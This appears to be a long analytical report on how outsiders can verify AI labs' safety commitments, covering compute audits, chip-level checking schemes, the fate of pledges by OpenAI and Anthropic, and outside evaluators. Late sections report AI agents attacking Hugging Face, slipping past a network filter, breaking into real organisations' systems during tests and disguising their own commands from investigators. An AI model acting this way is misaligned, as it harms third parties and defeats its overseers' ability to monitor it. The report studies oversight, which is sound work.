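$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{1{,}600}} = 0.01$$

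With 1,600 draws, the estimate would fall within about two percentage points of the true value 95% of the time. That is enough to tell 20% from 15%, but not from 19%. To get within half a point, the checker would need 25,600 draws.

Checking a sample of the logs can't reveal chips that are missing from the logs. The checker would have to compare the logs with purchase records, cloud invoices and electricity use, and visit some of the machines. If the checker estimated 216 million chip-hours from those records and the logs contained only 190 million, the developer would need to explain the other 26 million. The chips might have been idle or under repair during those hours, or the developer might have used them for a project it hadn't reported.

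### "As long as is necessary"

On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei said the company would pace the training and deployment of its AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that the systems must remain under human control and that the company would not give in to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times).

Very little of Amodei's commitment can be checked. "As long as is necessary" sets no minimum, so a week of testing could satisfy it. Confidence is a state of mind, and he did not say whose confidence counts or how strong it has to be. He named no test result that would show a model is unsafe, and no way to tell whether people still control it. An outsider might see that Anthropic released a model before its rival did, but not whether pressure was the reason.

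Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose to drive at 90 and spend the rest of its capacity on building the model in the right way. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports this alongside a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both can be true, because a company can speed up and still go slower than it could. But outsiders can't observe how fast Anthropic could have gone, which makes it hard to verify that it held back. A limit on the number or size of training runs in a year would be much easier to check.

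A checkable version of his promise might read:

> From 1 March 2027, Anthropic's chief executive will not authorise a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations until Anthropic has published the tests it will run on the model and the result on each test that would block its release. An outside evaluator with the same access as an employee will have the final model for at least 30 days. No customer will receive the model, and no Anthropic team will use it for other work, until the evaluator confirms in writing that Anthropic ran every test as published and that no result crossed a limit. Anthropic will publish the evaluator's statement, unedited, within seven days of release. If Anthropic breaks these terms, it will withdraw the model within 24 hours and pay $1 billion to a charity it has already named. Anthropic may change the terms only with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent and 90 days'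 public notice, and never for a model already in training.

According to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in September that the company would give outside evaluators the same access to its models that employees have, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. He did not make model releases conditional on the evaluators' approval.

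The promise not to bend to pressure needs different evidence. Before training begins, Anthropic could record how long it plans to test a model, then log every request to shorten that period, with the date and the requester's name. An evaluator could use those dates to test for amoral drift.

The $1 billion penalty might not be large enough. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would add 5% to sales, waiting 30 days costs about $280 million. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $500 million, so Anthropic should wait. If the model would add 20%, waiting costs about $1.1 billion, and Anthropic would wait only if it also expected more than $600 million in reputational damage.

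The redraft is also narrower than what Amodei said. A model could pass every published test and still be dangerous, and managers may come to treat 30 days as enough. Anthropic would do better to keep the broad promise and add the specific one as a minimum.

### Technical means of checking

Developers could adopt the simplest tools now. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. If a developer publishes the hash of its compute log every day, a checker who later receives the log can tell whether anyone has edited it since. A digital signature, which a chip makes with a secret key stored inside it, can also show which chip produced a record. Neither tool shows that the record was accurate. If an engineer labels a commercial job "safety research", the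 signature on that record will still be valid.

In remote attestation, a chip can use the same kind of key to prove what software it is running. Some chips can also run programs in a secure enclave, a sealed area that the machine's owner can't look into. Brundage and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a small image model this way took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data instead of 12.3, with slightly lower accuracy. That experiment used ordinary processors, and in 2020 specialised AI chips lacked secure enclaves.

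Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check limits on large training runs even if the developer is trying to cheat. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) It works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses the work and takes a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory. It stores a hash of the snapshot where the developer can't alter it.
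2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for physical tampering and reads the hashes.
4. The developer has to produce a training record that accounts for each snapshot, and the inspector checks that the record is genuine.

Each snapshot contains millions of numbers, so it would probably be very hard to invent an innocent record that produces exactly the same numbers.

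Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100 chips has promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and secretly trains one with twice that number. If it completes the forbidden half in 30 days with its chips at full speed, it needs about 3,800 of them, or 3.8% of its stock. With one snapshot every ten days on average, each of these chips has a 95% chance of recording at least one. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of containing evidence. To have a 90% chance of finding some, the inspector must check *n* chips, where

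$$1 - (1 - 0.036)^n \geq 0.9, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx 63$$

That is in line with the 771 inspections a year that Shavit calculates. A limit about thirteen times as high would require 60 a year, while one the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model that took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, would require about 24,300. The method therefore suits a limit on large runs, such as the one in the redraft of Amodei's promise, much better than a promise about safety research, which may consist of many small experiments.

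Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10²⁵ operations across ten million chips worldwide, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

The design had several unsolved problems when Shavit published it. Developers already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Software on a chip could not easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Checking a training record was also difficult, because repeating the run would take as much computing as the original, might not give exactly the same result, and could expose the developer's data. Later in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud developed tests for false training records that needed less computing, and tried them on models much smaller than those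 at the frontier.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the conflict between checking and secrecy. They let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that the safety entries in its log add up to at least 43.2 million chip-hours, while keeping each project secret. This needs only simple arithmetic. The proof would not show that the entries were labeled correctly, so someone would still have to inspect a sample of the jobs.

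Proving that a whole training run followed the rules is a far larger task than proving the result of a single test. Shavit judged that cryptographic methods were too inefficient for the most advanced models. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the work it covered, a proof for a $100 test would cost $100,000, and one for a $500 million training run would cost $500 billion.

In a 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues concluded that audits able to rule out serious deception by a developer were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, outsiders can get good evidence from a developer that cooperates, but much weaker evidence from one that tries to deceive them.

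### Promises to pay

Promises of money are easier to check than promises about safety. Accountants and courts already know how to count money, and a charity that expects a payment has a strong reason to complain if it doesn't arrive, while nobody has a comparable reason to complain when a lab skips a test.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The rate would rise as profits grew relative to world output. Under a hypothetical clause, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits above that. With world output at $120 trillion, a company that earned $600 billion would owe 1% of $480 billion, or $4.8 billion. One that earned $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion.

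Like OpenAI's old profit caps, such a promise costs little to make, because most companies will never earn that much. Its weak point is the definition of profit. A lab inside a larger group could report its earnings elsewhere in the group, and accounting rules can make reported profit very different from what a business earns, as with the non-cash charge behind most of Anthropic's loss in the first half of 2026. The company might also be powerful enough to resist collection by the time a large payment was due.

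Anthropic has made a different promise, to commit 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund. The fund now holds these shares, which are worth about $80 billion at $95 each (UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying TechCrunch). Investors can check the number of shares. It is harder to check whether anyone benefits, because the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns (The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*), and the money helps other people only when the fund pays it out. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers, about 0.25% of the fund's value. When Anthropic announced the fund in October, it said it would give governance details later. A minimum annual payment would make the promise much stronger.

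The fund may also receive another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by 50%. UA.News puts the first trigger at $124.50 a share, which is 50% above the listing price of $83. The second could be $166 if each step adds half the listing price, or $186.75 if each trigger is 50% above the last. Outsiders will be able to see when the price reaches a trigger, but the extra shares are at the board's discretion, so Anthropic won't have broken its word if the board gives nothing.

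Anthropic's founders have each pledged to donate 80%, but reports differ on what the 80% refers to. The Straits Times describes it as 80% of their equity, HeadTopics as 80% of their personal wealth. A founder with $20 billion in Anthropic shares and $5 billion in other assets would owe $16 billion under the first description and $20 billion under the second. The press accounts also give no deadline. Without one, outsiders couldn't tell whether a founder who still held all the shares in ten years had broken the pledge. A schedule, such as donating a tenth of the shares each year, would let them notice a broken promise while the founder could still make up for it.

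Anthropic's promise to match its employees' donations is more solid. It has reserved more than 550 million shares to cover pledges made before 30 September, so it can't easily run short later. But some donations may go into funds that pay charities only when the donor recommends it, so the charities could wait years for the money.

Developers could use the same approach to strengthen their safety promises by placing shares with an independent trustee, who must give them to charity if an evaluator finds a breach. The developer could not delay or dispute the payment once the evaluator had ruled. If keeping the promise costs $600 million and reputation is worth $100 million, a 50% chance of detection would require a deposit of more than $1 billion.

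### Measuring the wrong thing

A serious objection to relying on verifiable commitments is that developers will keep the promises outsiders can measure and neglect more important ones. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that narrow properties of a system are easier to verify than general ones, but that the public usually cares more about the general ones. For example, outsiders can check a model's score on one safety test far more easily than they can check whether the model is safe.

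Stronger enforcement can make this worse. If a lab owes $1 billion for falling short of 43.2 million chip-hours, and nothing for ignoring its researchers' warnings, its managers have a reason to use up the hours on large, easy experiments. They might take engineers away from investigating warnings to do it, and the lab would become less safe while meeting its target.

This is a good argument against relying on one number, particularly one that measures effort instead of results, but a weaker one against verification in general. Vague promises don't protect the important work either. A lab that has promised only to "prioritise safety" can also ignore its researchers, and nobody can show that it broke its word.

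Some of the distortion is avoidable. If an evaluator chooses some tests after training has finished, the developer has less chance to prepare for them, and the 2026 auditing paper by Brundage and colleagues recommends letting auditors set their own measures. Developers can also make checkable promises about how they will handle questions that need judgment. For example, a lab can promise that before releasing a model it will publish an independent expert's full opinion on whether the model is "safe enough", including any objections. Anyone can check whether the lab kept that promise, even though nobody can measure whether the model is safe enough and the expert may be wrong.

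The size of the penalty should depend on how closely the measure tracks what matters. A developer that misses a compute target by two points might have to explain the miss publicly, since the target is a rough guide to useful work. Giving the evaluator false logs deserves a far heavier penalty, because it undermines every other promise the evaluator checks.

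## How earlier commitments were kept, changed or dropped

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and can't do. The commitments set no deadlines or penalties, and nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

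### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of them independently judged every company on every indicator, and the whole team then discussed any disagreements between the two.

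The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies published something about their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only they had tested for every type of risk the commitment listed.

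Companies scored worst on securing model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators. The average therefore can't exceed 10 points out of 48, or 20.8%.

A company could score zero without breaking a commitment. The companies had promised to publish reports on only one of the eight subjects, and describing their defences in detail would help thieves. Some high scores are just as misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, eight of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

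The study also can't show that the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies signed. A company that already paid outsiders to find flaws got the same point as one that started because of its promise to the White House.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. If two researchers using the same rubric differed on about a quarter of the cases, a company and its critics could easily disagree in good faith.

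### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A few others joined later. Each company's framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one when the Seoul summit opened. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, just before the deadline. xAI had published only a draft by then and promised a final version within three months, but did not release it until August. Mistral, a French developer that had also signed, published nothing by the deadline.

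The promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them. A company could meet the deadline with a framework that would never require it to stop developing a model.

### Two indices

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on what they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the fall may be due to changes to the index, which has new indicators and includes companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

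The three highest scores went to companies that sell mainly to businesses, a group that includes IBM and the software company Writer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The index's researchers suggest that these five don't want to score badly but gain little from standing out. Yet the same five were among the top six in the study by Wang and colleagues, so a company's rank depends heavily on which disclosures are counted. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports also scored considerably higher on the index.

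The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and it asks a panel of independent experts to grade nine companies. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades vary a great deal by subject:

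| Subject | Indicators | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |

Companies did best at sharing information and worst at preparing to control systems that could threaten humanity. These grades reflect conduct more closely than a transparency score does, but the experts still rely largely on what companies publish or report in a survey. Neither index would be likely to reveal that a company had skipped a cyberattack test without telling anyone. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

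Rankings can also change quickly. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) listed Meta among the companies with the worst grades in December 2025. Seven months later, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

The reviewers addressed broken promises more directly in their comments than in their grades. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They also criticised companies that had once restricted military work for turning towards it, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the findings.

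### OpenAI's 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to this problem, though people usually describe the pledge as a promise to the team. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many others to contribute.

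OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but left unclear how that share would be spread over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said nobody ever told the team how. The pledge could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth.

Even on the most generous reading of OpenAI's promise, the compute it covered would soon have become a small share of the company's total. If that total tripled every year, 20% of the July 2023 amount would be less than 1% of it by the fourth year.

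About half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but the sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

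Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left the company in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But several people gave the same account, and Leike supported part of it under his own name. This is good evidence that the team got much less than 20%. It is weaker evidence of how much compute the rest of OpenAI used on the problem.

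Five US senators, including Brian Schatz, then wrote to OpenAI about the pledge. In the letter, published by Schatz's office, they asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it was dedicating. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that the company would keep its promise (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). OpenAI said in the reply that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team". Its answer on this point gave no figure for the compute it had used.

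OpenAI was right that it had never reserved all the compute for one team. But in 2023 it promised the compute to "superintelligence alignment" and described the team's work as additional to making products like ChatGPT safer. By 2024 the pledge covered "AI safety" in general. As in the hypothetical compute audit described earlier, a broader definition can raise the reported share without anyone doing more research.

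It also became less clear what total the 20% referred to. In a post on X that NDTV reproduces, Sam Altman wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources", without mentioning what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the total includes everything OpenAI bought later, 20% of it could be far more compute than originally promised.

The original four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI can still claim it has time to deliver. Outsiders will be no better able to judge then than they are now unless OpenAI publishes its compute records and says what it counts as safety work. Most of what they know came from people who feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI's departure agreements had threatened to take back the equity of former staff who criticised it. Altman said the company had never done this, and it later told the senators it wouldn't enforce such terms.

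### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards that Anthropic must have ready before its models reach a given level of dangerous ability. The ASL-3 safeguards, for example, are meant to prevent people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and to prevent theft of its weights.

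Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safeguards fall behind its models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

The pledge was clearer than most, but Anthropic judged for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it could change the policy. On its page of updates, Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions. These are the main changes:

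| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduces the pause pledge |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Allows six months between evaluations instead of three |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause pledge, adds public goals and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause |
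| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic reported several small breaches of its own policy in October 2024. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and one set wasn't designed to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic considered the risk minimal and concluded that it needed better tracking and a more flexible policy. Outsiders probably would not have discovered the breaches if Anthropic hadn't published them.

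Anthropic made the May 2025 change, which also looks minor, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. The company may have had good reasons to think that no lab could yet stop a sophisticated insider. But a rule against changing the standard for a model already in training would have forced Anthropic to meet the old one or admit that it hadn't.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations now include stricter safeguards that Anthropic once required of itself. The company still makes some promise to hold back, but according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition is hard to check because outsiders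 don't know which unreleased models each lab has.

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it grades its own progress on them. One of the first goals was to launch ambitious research projects on information security. Anthropic declared this goal achieved after five weeks because the projects had started, and then set more detailed goals for them. The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under certain conditions, outside experts must review a nearly complete version of the report, but Anthropic's models at the time did not meet those conditions.

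### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic mainly argues that a careful lab that stops alone can make the world more dangerous. In that case, the company said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive similarly told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor). Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

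Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it released version 3.0. Its test results had become too ambiguous to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were so slow that newer models were released before the studies finished. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable state attackers.

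These are real problems. Anthropic could have kept a pledge it expected to break, weakened the safeguards until they were easy to meet, or announced that it was withdrawing the pledge. Announcing the withdrawal is the most honest of these options.

But Anthropic already knew that rivals might not be careful, since its original plan was to start a "race to the top" by getting them to copy its policy. A pledge to pause only puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals keep going. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast because he expects to want to get free later, so ropes he could undo himself would be useless.

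*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, says that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some have concluded that no lab's safety promises are worth anything, and ask why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

In a narrow sense, Anthropic probably didn't break its word. It had always said it would revise the policy, it announced the change, and nobody has shown that it was training a model for which it lacked the required safeguards. But the timing supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the policy's thresholds for automating AI research. Two weeks later, it removed the pause pledge. Crossing that threshold would not have automatically triggered a pause, but the pledge was becoming more likely to matter.

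The change also fits badly with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic agreed not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. The Seoul wording requires little, though, because Anthropic can still keep that promise by moving the thresholds.

### The pauses of 2026

Later in 2026 both companies stopped work they wanted to do. OpenAI did so after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold until 28 August.

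In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traces the pause to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links it to incidents over the summer. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

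In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. It halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). A training environment is a simulated task, such as repairing software, in which a model earns rewards for success.

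These decisions show that a lab can stop even when it is no longer firmly committed to doing so and a rival is close behind. They are weaker evidence that a lab would make a large sacrifice for safety, because in each case the company was responding to something that had already gone wrong and also had legal and commercial reasons to stop. Business customers would hesitate to buy a model that ignores instructions about which systems it may enter. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have cost OpenAI less than holding back a model that customers liked but that could help criminals. Neither company has published an estimate of what its pauses cost.

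| Decision | What outsiders could confirm | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | The wording, and the end of the team | How much compute went to safety work |
| Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge | The text and date of each version | How close its models were to triggering a pause |
| OpenAI's training pauses | The announcements | Which runs stopped, and what OpenAI fixed before restarting |
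| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether customers can use the model | The test results, and how much they influenced the decision |
| Anthropic's halted evaluations | Outside partners would know about their own tests | Whether similar tests continued inside the company |
| Anthropic's paused training environments | The announcement | Which environments it paused, and for how long |

Lawmakers had trouble establishing even the basic facts behind the first of these pauses. In a letter, Representative Casar's office (2026) asked OpenAI to publish its logs of the Hugging Face incident, and to say when the agent had reached the internet and whether OpenAI had discovered the breach before or after Hugging Face did. On 26 August, METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, but it covered the attack, not whether OpenAI had stopped training. Both companies have since promised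 to admit embedded evaluators, who could observe a pause directly.

### Investors, rivals or vague wording

Vague wording played a part in nearly every case. Because of it, the two scorers of the White House commitments disagreed in about a quarter of cases, and OpenAI could count the same 20% in several ways. Anthropic's thresholds were much more detailed, but the company still couldn't tell whether its models had crossed them. Vagueness makes it less risky for a company to abandon a promise, because critics struggle to prove that the promise was broken, but it doesn't give the company a reason to abandon it.

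Rivalry is the best-supported motive, at least for Anthropic, which gave it as a reason. That explanation isn't conclusive, because a company might prefer to blame its rivals than admit that it wanted the revenue. A comparison of the four labs that weakened their pause commitments provides stronger evidence. All four compete with one another, but only OpenAI and Anthropic have relied mainly on outside investors, so rivalry can explain the whole pattern more easily than pressure from venture investors can.

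There is little direct evidence that investors demanded any of these changes. No public document shows an investor asking OpenAI to withhold chips from Superalignment or Anthropic to drop its pause. Most of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's difficulties got worse after the attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, when commercial interests had just prevailed over the board. But Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team had also lost the person best able to argue for its budget. One source said the chip shortage had existed from the start.

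Investors could still influence whether companies kept their commitments, even without making demands. OpenAI's Superalignment team competed for chips with products that brought in revenue, and OpenAI needed that revenue to attract its next round of funding. Anthropic needs growth to meet its compute commitments. But Google also weakened its commitment, even though it can cover its costs from advertising.

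## Outside auditors and evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that AI labs let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI on 12 September. Embedded evaluators can read internal records and talk to engineers, so they might notice if a test was skipped.

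By late November the two companies had arrangements with six organisations, on widely varying terms. An "evaluator" can be a team that decides for itself what to publish, or a few specialists who need the lab's permission to publish anything.

### From scope to publication

An audit begins with an agreement on its scope, meaning the questions the auditor will try to answer and the systems and period the audit will cover. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company let in two researchers from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers had seven questions to answer (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The scope excluded earlier incidents in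 training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, so readers could learn a great deal about what the agents did but very little about how managers responded.

The auditor then needs access to evidence. The three researchers originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They raised questions in their first draft about how OpenAI had compiled the data, so OpenAI invited them back. When they pointed out gaps in their second draft, OpenAI invited them again and gave them a fuller set of data. They spent six days there in total and received more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The extra visits helped them correct at least one mistake. Until the third visit, they had thought "PHASEONE", the name of an agent, was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

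The researchers also interviewed OpenAI's staff and ran experiments using about $400,000 of free computing credits. But three people working eight-hour days for six days would have less than seven minutes for each of the 1,300 transcripts, which were extremely long. The researchers gave much of the reading to AI agents, whose work they describe as often unreliable. Some of the evidence was also false, because agents had disguised some of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated, though only on a small scale.

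METR follows a lighter process when it reviews a developer's risk report about itself. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, METR received the unredacted report and a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. For a later report, it got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The developer may revise its report during the review. When Anthropic did this in early 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions so that readers could tell which version each opinion covered.

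Before publication, the developer usually checks a draft for errors and asks the auditor to remove secrets. This review is also its best chance to influence the conclusions. OpenAI commented on the Hugging Face report's structure, emphasis and tone as well as its facts, and Wijk and colleagues made edits in response. They stand by their conclusions, but admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher without that worry.

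OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The researchers were allowed to state whether redactions affected their conclusions, and they said none did except where noted.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence they can support.

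| Level | What the auditor examines | What it takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company provides | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More confidential material, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible |
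| AAL-4 | The same range, with evidence strong enough to rule out serious deception | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | Not yet feasible |

If a lab skipped its cyberattack test but claimed to have run it, an AAL-1 auditor would probably believe the claim, though the auditor could test the model and might discover that it was dangerous. An AAL-2 auditor could ask the release team for the logs and find that there were none, but a forged log might still fool that auditor. An AAL-4 auditor would have to detect the forgery even if several employees had helped make it.

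Most outside assessments in January 2026 relied on public information and products. Even the better ones usually covered one model and depended on what the company chose to share, so Brundage and colleagues rate the best current practice at AAL-1. Companies could reach AAL-2 mostly by giving assessors access to more of their records and staff. The top two levels need more trained auditors than exist and methods that don't yet work at this scale, such as proving that a log of computing use is complete. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments, donors and labs pay for research and early trials.

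Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover the whole company, including its security and its use of unreleased models. The Hugging Face attack six months later supported this view, because it involved a model that no customer had used. Because labs change their systems constantly, an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. For example, a finding that a safeguard works might lapse when the lab replaces the model behind it.

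### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's.

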